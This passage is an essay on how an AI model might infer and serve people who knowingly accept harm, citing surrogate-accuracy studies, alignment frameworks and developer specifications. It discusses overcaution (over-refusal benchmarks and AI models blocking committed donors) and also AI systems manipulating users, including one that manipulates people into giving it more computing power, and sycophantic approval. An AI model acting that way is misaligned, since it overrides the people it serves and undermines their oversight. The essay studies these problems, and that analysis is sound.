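The answer also depends heavily on the AI's starting probabilities. If it assumed that people are basically selfish, so that anyone who offers a kidney to a stranger has probably made a mistake, it might begin with 0.10 for A and 0.75 for B, leaving the rest of the table unchanged. After the woman had gone ahead and accepted the safer operation, it would still put the probability that she had misjudged the risk at 0.51, and that she knowingly accepted the cost at only 0.31. The AI would think she was more likely to be confused, even though she had answered as we would expect an informed and generous person to answer.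 The evidence on real donors, who have months to reconsider, makes such a starting point hard to defend.

The way the AI asks can also distort the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the products. If the AI frightened the woman with its description of the risks and she withdrew, it would learn little about what she had wanted.

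### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Families face a similar problem when a patient can no longer speak. In many places, a relative or friend acts as the patient's *surrogate* and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. Surrogates may have known the patient for decades, so their accuracy gives some idea of how hard it is to infer another person's wishes.

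David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined the results of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates tried to guess their answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the data covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 situations. More than 90 percent of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law.

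Other reviews give similar figures with a wide spread. In the dementia studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers, median agreement was 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. It is also unclear how much discussing these decisions in advance helps. One of the dementia studies found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, but Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant improvement overall. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

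Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered what the patient would want after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right about 96 percent of the patients. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused it. Someone who knew nothing about the patients and guessed that they all wanted the drug would have been right more often than the surrogates, but wrong about all five who didn't.

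The researchers corrected for this with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the choice about the drug, chance would have produced 95.1 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. In another scenario it was slightly below zero.

An AI that accepted the common view that everyone wants not to be harmed would be highly accurate about medical treatment, because most people do want to be protected. It would be wrong about people like Georgette Malette, who refused blood transfusions, and measuring its overall accuracy would hardly reveal those errors.

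Surrogates may also base their decisions on something other than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people couldn't entirely set aside their own wishes when deciding for a partner. It also suggests that some errors arise because partners feel differently about risk. A wife might know exactly what her husband values and still choose an operation he would have thought too dangerous.

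### AI predictors of patients' preferences

Since surrogates are wrong so often, some ethicists have proposed using a computer to help. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a detailed plan for a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would ask large numbers of people which treatments they would want, and record their age, education, religion, values and experiences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

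Such a tool would often be the only alternative to the family's guess. Most people never write down their wishes, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that the documents that do exist often don't cover the patient's situation. The tool would be most useful when medical knowledge alone can't determine what to do. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) notes that there is often no single best treatment, because the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks against the benefits.

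Critics object that a patient may not want what people like her want. Miss T's mother was a Jehovah's Witness, so a predictor that relied on Miss T's background might have wrongly counted her among people who refuse blood. Critics also object on principle that a decision about someone's treatment should reflect her own values and not her race, age or income.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version of the predictor that would learn from the individual patient. They would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the patient's own writing, such as her emails and social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects this proposal and suggests a different AI tool.

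A personal predictor would have evidence that surveys lack, but that evidence would be ambiguous in the same way as it was for the AI with the kidney donor. Suppose a patient often posted that she would never want to live on a machine. This may have been a considered decision, or she may have had a false idea of what the machines are like. A model that imitates her well would repeat the refusal either way. To find out which it was, someone would have had to ask her while she could still answer.

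Tests of language models on psychological experiments give some reason for caution about the demographic approach. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz et al., 2026) used a collection of experiments with about 208,000 participants. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that giving the models available facts about each participant, including age, education, nationality and diagnoses, made practically no difference to how well they predicted what that person did. Few of these experiments resemble a decision about life support, and a statistical model built from surveys about treatment might do better. But a model that can describe a 70-year-old widow believably may still be unable to predict what a particular widow would choose.

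### What language models assume about people

An AI assistant interpreting a harmful request will usually be a language model, and its starting assumptions about people come from training. If it overestimates how rational people are, it will overlook their mistakes, and if it overestimates how selfish they are, it will see mistakes where there are none, as in the donor example.

There is fairly good evidence that language models have overestimated how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) asked several models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using thousands of problems that real people had answered. The paper defines the rational choice as the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule, but GPT-4o's predictions of those choices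 had a correlation of 0.94 with it when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to the humans' actual choices than its predictions for humans were.

They then tested inference in the other direction, from choices to preferences. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked someone else's 47 choices according to how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain item. GPT-4o's ranking was almost the same as theirs when the items were candies (a correlation of 0.97), but less similar when they were electric shocks (0.87). Shocks are harder because someone who picks one bad option over another may not like either.

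People interpreted these choices almost as if the chooser were perfectly rational. A language model that makes the same assumption will therefore seem sensible to its users, even when it is wrong about them. The assumption may be especially risky in decisions about harm. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how people and language models choose between gambles and found that people were far less consistent when they could only lose than when they could gain. An AI that infers a firm preference from one choice between two losses may be reading too much into that choice.

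The models in the study of gambles are now old, but newer ones have not clearly improved in this respect. Binz and colleagues compared *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful assistants or to reason step by step. The base models were best at predicting what people did, and the versions trained to reason were worst. The Decoder reports that in one family of models, the gap between base models and assistants grew with each generation. Centaur, which Binz and other researchers trained specifically on human behavior, did much better, so this kind of error is not inevitable.

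In a *dictator game*, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. People give away about 28 percent on average. Some keep everything, many split it evenly and a few give it all away. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly predicted that these three groups would appear but got their sizes wrong, overestimating altruism and underestimating self-interest. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) made a benchmark from 106 versions of the game, and none of the four chatbots they tested met it.

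Other studies look at how models play such games themselves, rather than how they expect people to play. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the amount of money. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players could contribute to a common fund over several rounds. People contributed less as the game went on, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that even when models and people make the same choices, this doesn't show that their reasons are the same.

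Both errors would make an AI too quick to go along with the kidney donor's request. If it overestimated her rationality, it would put too little weight on the possibility that she had misjudged the risk. If it also overestimated people's generosity, it would be too ready to believe that she was making a knowing sacrifice. It might then book the appointments without asking either question. However, gambles and small gifts of money are very different from surgery. Developers also train assistants to be careful about health, which could make a model more likely to see a mistake in any request that involves harm.

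## What should an AI do when its principal accepts harm?

Suppose the woman who wants to give a kidney to a stranger has heard the risks, decided to go ahead and said she would prefer the safer operation. Her AI can be fairly confident, but not certain, that she is making a knowing sacrifice, and it still has to decide whether to book the surgery.

That depends partly on what the AI is supposed to serve. Iason Gabriel listed six possible answers in a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. For the donor, they would mean:

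- *Instructions*: what she literally tells the AI to do, such as booking a date.
- *Expressed intentions*: what she means by it, which includes finding a hospital with a good record.
- *Revealed preferences*: what her behavior suggests she prefers. If she has put off a blood test three times, the AI might conclude that she would rather keep her kidney.
- *Informed preferences*: what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts.
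- *Interests*: what is best for her, whether or not she wants it.
- *Values*: what is morally right, as she or her society sees it.

An AI could be intent-aligned in Christiano's sense if it serves her intentions or her informed preferences, but not if it serves her interests regardless of her wishes. Four policies for handling a principal who accepts harm draw on different parts of this list.

### Presume that she wants to avoid harm

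An AI could assume that each person wants to avoid harm until it has evidence that she doesn't. It would then be using her interests as a first guess at her informed preferences. Doctors do something similar when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency.

The best argument for this policy is that nearly all people care about their health but rarely mention it when they ask for something. If the donor asks for a train to the hospital and two trains would get her there on time, the AI should book the one that lets her sleep. She loses nothing she values, and she doesn't have to think of everything herself.

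The AI has good reason to presume that the donor wishes to avoid harm, but not that this wish outweighs her wish to help. If it refuses to book surgery until a donor shows that she doesn't care about her own health, it will turn away people who make ordinary sacrifices, because they do care. It will help only those who are indifferent to being harmed, the people a clinician would worry about most. The AI should instead look for evidence that the donor has weighed the harm against what she hopes to achieve and accepted it.

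### Judge harm by her own values

Another policy is to count something as harm only if it is bad by the principal's own standards. The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a test in 2020 that does this without requiring the AI to know what her standards are. He called it *non-obstruction*. For each goal *P* that she might have, let *V*<sub>off</sub>(*P*) be how well she could achieve it without the AI, and *V*<sub>on</sub>(*P*) how well she could achieve it with the AI switched on. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals *S* if

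*V*<sub>on</sub>(*P*) ≥ *V*<sub>off</sub>(*P*) for every *P* in *S*.

With invented scores out of 100, two AIs might affect the donor like this:

| Goal she might have | No AI | AI that helps with whatever she decides | AI that steers her away from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a kidney | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Protect her health | 90 | 92 | 95 |

An AI that steers a potential kidney donor away from surgery fails the test because it would leave her worse off if she wants to donate. It fails even if she actually wants to protect her health, because the test covers both possibilities. An AI that booked the operation and ignored her when she changed her mind would also fail, because it would leave her worse off if she wants to protect her health.

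Turner's reason for the test was that we can't specify our goals exactly. An AI built to pursue one goal as hard as possible is likely to be terrible for every other goal, including the one we actually have. He thought this explained why researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them and they don't manipulate people.

One reader objected that the test can stop an AI from sharing useful information. Suppose a climber hasn't decided whether she cares more about reaching the summit or coming home uninjured. If the AI tells her how many people die on her route, she will hesitate more. If her goal is the summit, this would lower her chance of reaching it from 70 to 69 percent, and if her goal is to stay uninjured, it would raise her chance from 60 to 80 percent. Under the test, the AI can't warn her, because the warning would slightly reduce her chance of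 achieving one of the goals. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the reader agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. If the AI only had to preserve 98 percent of her original chance of achieving each goal, it could warn her, since 69 is about 98.6 percent of 70.

The reader also pointed out that the test depends on how well the AI expects people to pursue their goals. If the AI assumes the climber never makes a mistake, it can lead her onto a ridge where one slip would kill her and still pass the test. Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand what we want from AI, not as a rule for training it. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't give developers a procedure to follow.

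The designers also have to choose the set *S*. Suppose a man in acute distress wants to hurt himself. If *S* includes that goal, the AI must not make it harder for him to achieve. Leaving the goal out means deciding that the AI may obstruct it, and the designers need a reason for that from outside the test. The comparison with having no AI also sets a low standard, since an AI that ignored him would pass.

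### When a sacrifice is not a harm

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, gave a formal account of when an AI avoids harming its user. They let *U* be the user's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and call an AI's policy *beneficial* if the expected value of *U* is at least 0. A policy that pushes it below 0 harms her by this standard. They prove that an AI is beneficial if it meets three conditions:

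- *Obedience*: it shuts down whenever she tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: it makes sure she asks it to stop whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse for her than stopping.
- *Caution*: stopping would not itself leave her expected utility below 0.

She asks the AI to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and it complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the AI always stopped, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

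They also proved a version of Turner's idea. An AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the user's values and behavior that leaves her as vigilant as before.

One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still stops when it should, because it has worked out what she really wants. But if she comes to care only about the chatbot doing what she says, her expected utility falls to −1, when shutting it down would have given her 0. An AI that overrides the donor because it thinks it knows her deeper wish takes the same risk. It may guess correctly and still fail her if she wanted to make the decision herself.

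In the earlier model of the kidney donor, the woman who knowingly accepted the loss came out at +10 by her own values. The woman who misjudged the risk expected to lose 2 and come out at +3, but she actually loses 10, so she gets 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5. By this standard, the AI harms the second woman but not the first.

An AI can therefore help with an endorsed sacrifice and still be aligned in both senses, even if the person has no secret wish for protection. An AI that helps the committed donor is intent-aligned because it is trying to do what she wants. If she is the judge, it is also impact-aligned, because it brings about something she considers good.

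The donor may still have lost well-being, because *U* covers everything she cares about. Her sister may think the AI did something terrible, and Hubinger's test doesn't settle whose judgment counts. It seems reasonable to let the donor judge what happens to her own body, but an AI that later reports that she "was not harmed" should explain what it means by that.

This policy's main weakness is that it relies on knowing her values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both refer to the user's true utility, and that developers with access to it could simply build an AI to maximize it. On Gabriel's list, the policy serves her informed preferences, or her values as she defines them, but the AI still needs a way to find out what they are.

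### Protect her options separately

Mitelut and colleagues would not let the protection of a person's agency depend on her wishes. They assign each goal *g* a value *f*(*g*), which reflects how much the goal would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. To evaluate an action, an AI adds up these values as they would be afterwards:

*K* = Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

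The multiplier *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if goal *i* keeps or gains value, and a penalty factor, ζ<sub>*i*</sub>, if the goal loses value. The AI then chooses the action with the highest sum of *K* and the approval it expects from her.

Suppose a donor has two goals worth 10 each, and the surgery would lower one of them to 8. Her approval of the surgery adds 25. Without a penalty, going ahead scores 25 + 10 + 8 = 43, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so the AI helps. If ζ is −5, the damaged goal contributes −5 × 8 = −40, so going ahead scores 25 + 10 − 40 = −5 and the AI doesn't help.

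The formula penalizes destroying a goal less than damaging it. If the surgery destroyed the goal completely, the goal's value would be 0 and the penalty would be −5 × 0 = 0. Going ahead would then score 35, and the AI would help. Developers could fix this by making the penalty depend on how much value the goal loses.

The best argument for protecting agency is that people's wishes change. People who regret losing an option can't always get it back, and those who die can't reconsider. People's present wishes are also a poor safeguard if the AI has helped to shape them. *Position* (2024), the conference version of the proposal, says only that agency "may need to be separated" from intent, whereas the earlier version said that it needed to be.

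The main problem is that the model counts only goals that promote a person's own well-being. So it may give no value to the donor's wish to save a stranger and count only what she gives up. Mitelut and colleagues also have a version that adds up everyone's goals, which would include the recipient's. But if the penalty for the donor's loss is infinite, no benefit to the recipient can outweigh it.

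People also close off options on purpose. A monk who doesn't eat after noon wants dinner to be unavailable, and a couple who marry give up other possible partners. An AI that treated every closed option as a loss would work against commitments people are glad they made.

Of the items on Gabriel's list, this policy mostly serves the principal's interests. Mitelut and colleagues bring it closer to serving society's values when they suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A milder version would treat the permanent loss of an option as a reason to check a decision carefully, but not to refuse.

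### Ask, inform and wait

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended *soft paternalism* in *Harm to Self* (1986). On this view, the state may stop an adult from harming herself only if her choice is substantially involuntary, or if it needs time to find out whether it is. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and nobody has time to warn him, a passerby may pull him back, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may cross.

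Feinberg also imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. The patient might give any of three explanations:

- He doesn't believe the drug is harmful. Then he wants a harmless drug, and refusing him this one doesn't go against what he is after.
- He knows it is harmful but thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg thought that this choice was his to make.
- He wants the drug because it will harm him. Feinberg thought that this gives us reason to suspect that he isn't choosing voluntarily, and to look into it.

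An AI could respond to the possible explanations of the donor's request in the same way. It would correct a mistaken belief, respect a trade the donor makes knowingly and look more closely at a wish to be harmed. Feinberg also thought a choice has to be more fully voluntary when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. A hiker who packs thin gloves may need only a reminder, while someone giving up an organ should have time to reconsider.

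Feinberg was writing about criminal law, which is backed by force. An AI that declines to help someone with a plan usually leaves her free to carry it out herself, so a refusal needs less justification than a government ban. But secretly canceling her appointment or hiding a letter from the hospital is much closer to coercion than an open refusal is, because she can't respond to what she doesn't know about.

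Asking gives the AI better evidence and leaves the decision with the principal. The AI starts from her instructions and intentions and tries to learn her informed preferences. But an AI can also use questions to wear someone down. If the donor has understood the risks and confirmed her choice after a month, repeating the same warning a fifth time won't tell the AI anything new. The AI should stop asking when no likely answer would change what it does.

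### Which mistake can she undo?

An AI can make two mistakes with the donor. It can help her do something she would have rejected if she had understood it, or it can block something she is committed to. As an invented example, suppose the AI thinks a quarter of requests like hers are mistakes. Helping a mistaken donor does 100 units of harm, and turning away a committed one does 40. The expected harm is then 0.25 × 100 = 25 from helping at once and 0.75 × 40 = 30 from refusing.

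The AI could also inform her, wait and then follow her answer. Suppose this costs everyone 2 in time and trouble, that 80 percent of the mistaken donors withdraw, and that the process puts off 10 percent of the committed ones. The expected cost is

2 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 40 = 10.

Waiting is much better than either alternative here. It would stop being the best choice if the delay caused a loss of more than 17, for example because the recipient was likely to die in the meantime.

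Refusals are often easier to reverse than surgery. If an AI won't book a kidney donor's operation, she can call the hospital herself, but she can't get her kidney back after surgery. This is a good reason for the AI to prefer a delay when it is unsure, but a weaker reason to refuse outright, because a refusal can also become permanent if the recipient dies or the donor becomes too old to give. If the AI manages her mail, money and medical records, she may not be able to arrange the operation without it.

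Being overruled can also be a harm in itself. Georgette Malette survived because of a transfusion and still sued the doctor who gave it to her. An AI that compared only the physical outcomes would not count the transfusion as a mistake.

### Four people who accept harm

The policies can work together. The principal's own values are the best standard for what counts as harm, asking and waiting help the AI to apply it, and the presumption against harm fills in what she leaves unsaid. The possible loss of options helps the AI decide how long to wait. Used alone, each policy would lead to different advice:

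| | Presume she wants safety | Use her own values | Protect options | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney donor | Choose the least harmful operation | Help if she knows the cost | May oppose the surgery | Inform her, then follow her answer |
| Climber without oxygen | Pack oxygen | Leave it behind | Oppose the climb if the risk is high | Check that she knows the risk |
| Believer refusing blood | Treat her unless she has refused | Respect the refusal | Favor a transfusion | Ask before an emergency |
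| Person in acute distress | Protect him | Depends on which of his wishes count | Protect him | Delay and bring in other people |

The kidney donor is the easiest case, because transplant centers already provide most of the safeguards. Her AI can give her accurate information and ask whether anyone is pressuring her, but it has little reason to add another waiting period. If the centers did no screening, the AI would need to be more careful.

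Suppose a climber wants to reach the summit of Everest without bottled oxygen. If an AI assumed she wanted to be safe and secretly packed some, it would undermine her goal. The AI should check that she knows how much more dangerous the climb is without the oxygen, then look for ways to protect her that preserve the challenge, such as better weather forecasts.

Lack of oxygen can impair a climber's judgment high on the mountain, so before she leaves, she could ask the AI to tell her to turn back at two in the afternoon, however much she argues. If she is close to the summit at two and wants to continue, the AI should give the warning and remind her why she asked for it. Siding with her earlier decision is reasonable because she made it with a clear head for this exact situation. Without that instruction, the AI would have weaker grounds for arguing with her.

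An AI serving a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood can help most before any emergency. It can ask her in private whether the refusal is her own, which products it covers and whether she knows about her religion's changes in 2026. If she later arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding, a delay may decide whether she lives. Doctors can't undo a transfusion she didn't want, or her death if she had changed her mind about refusing. The AI should then give them her refusal, its date and any evidence that she had changed her mind. It shouldn't withhold her refusal card because it expects that she would rather live.

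The man in acute distress lost his job this afternoon. Late at night he tells his AI that he wants to hurt himself and asks for its help. The AI should not help him. It should take him seriously, ask whether he is in immediate danger, and encourage him to contact someone he trusts, a crisis line or emergency services. It can do this without assuming that he has no settled wishes, because a short delay does very little harm even if his wish is settled, and helping him could lead to his death if it isn't.

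Research supports this approach, finding that about nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not go on to die by suicide. Wishes like his often change, and if he gets through the night, he can decide about the rest of his life later. He can still make many choices now, such as whom to call and whether he wants company.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". These are separate items on Gabriel's list, and Claude has to use judgment when they conflict.

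The January 2026 edition also covers legal activities that are dangerous only to the person who asks for help. Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favor her autonomy, which fits the climber well. But when someone's life is at risk, Claude should always be willing to point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deployed it has restricted what it can discuss.

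Anthropic is wary of rigid protective rules, such as always recommending professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. Training Claude to follow this rule even when it isn't in the person's interest might teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about meeting that person's needs.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) similarly aims to maximize users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible" while setting rules to limit harm. The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. If the subject comes up, it should help the person feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources if the danger is imminent. OpenAI added stricter principles for teenagers in December 2025.

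OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing "serious harm to users or others" among the company's goals. But because OpenAI values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", it wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. A model that overrode the donor to serve her deeper interests would go against this approach.

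Both companies treat a crisis differently from an ordinary risky choice, and neither tells its models to assume that everyone secretly wants protection. The hard cases fall between a crisis and an ordinary risky choice, such as a calm person with a dangerous plan that she has never explained.

### Are models too protective or too compliant?

Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones, while Gemini was much less likely to answer directly overall. But the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle, so a person with a legitimate question might get no answer, and someone at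 risk might get one they shouldn't have.

Longer conversations are harder for AI models to handle well. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 percent for the earlier Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests on these subjects. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent. Both companies graded their own models by their own standards, and both have since released newer models.

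The benchmark OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Developers who make a model more protective therefore risk making it less useful to people like the climber.

Models can also be too quick to approve of what people do. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. An AI with this tendency might praise the donor's generosity when it should check whether she understands the operation.

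*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how an AI handles a principal's decisions. It measures, among other things, whether a model asks clarifying questions, corrects misinformation and leaves important decisions to the user. The models' support for human agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.

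These tests provide little evidence about how models treat people who knowingly accept harm. A better test would present a model with pairs of people who make the same request, one with a settled reason and one with a mistaken belief. It would count how often the model blocked the first and helped the second.

### If the AI talked her into it

An AI that may help with any sacrifice its principal endorses could persuade her to endorse one. Suppose the donor had never thought about giving a kidney until her AI brought it up. It then mentioned the subject every evening and praised her whenever she showed interest. By the time she asks it to book the surgery, she sincerely wants to go ahead, so her current values give it no reason to stop.

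This is a realistic worry. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, now an old model. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Changing someone's opinion in a short debate is much easier than persuading them to give up an organ, but an assistant may talk to the same person every day for years.

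An AI that met Carey and Everitt's conditions couldn't use threats or deception to avoid being shut down, but it could still influence a user's mood or preferences if it did enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. People are better off on balance, so they have no reason to shut it down.

Comparing the donor's decision with what she wanted before the AI raised the subject would help, but it isn't enough. Mitelut and colleagues ran a simulation in which an AI worked only from a person's original values, so that it couldn't respond to changes it had caused. The person's choices still narrowed, though by less. Mitelut and colleagues also cite evidence that people can feel in control of actions that something else has caused, so asking the donor whether the decision was her own isn't enough either.

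Turner's shoe example suggests a better question, which is whether the person would have made the same choice if she had wanted something different. If a person asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever she originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated her. Similarly, if a woman who cared less about strangers would have come out of the donor's conversations with the same plan, the donor's decision reflects the AI's influence more than her own values. If the AI only told her that people can donate and answered her questions, women with different values would have reached different decisions.

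The same question applies to an AI that talks people *out* of sacrifices. If it describes the surgery so frighteningly that every donor withdraws, it has obstructed the donors who were committed, even if everything it said was true.

An AI that has influenced a decision is badly placed to judge whether the decision is free. American transplant centers must give each living donor an independent advocate who isn't routinely involved in transplants. If a donor's AI was the first to suggest giving a kidney, it should tell the donor and the advocate that it did, and let them talk without it.
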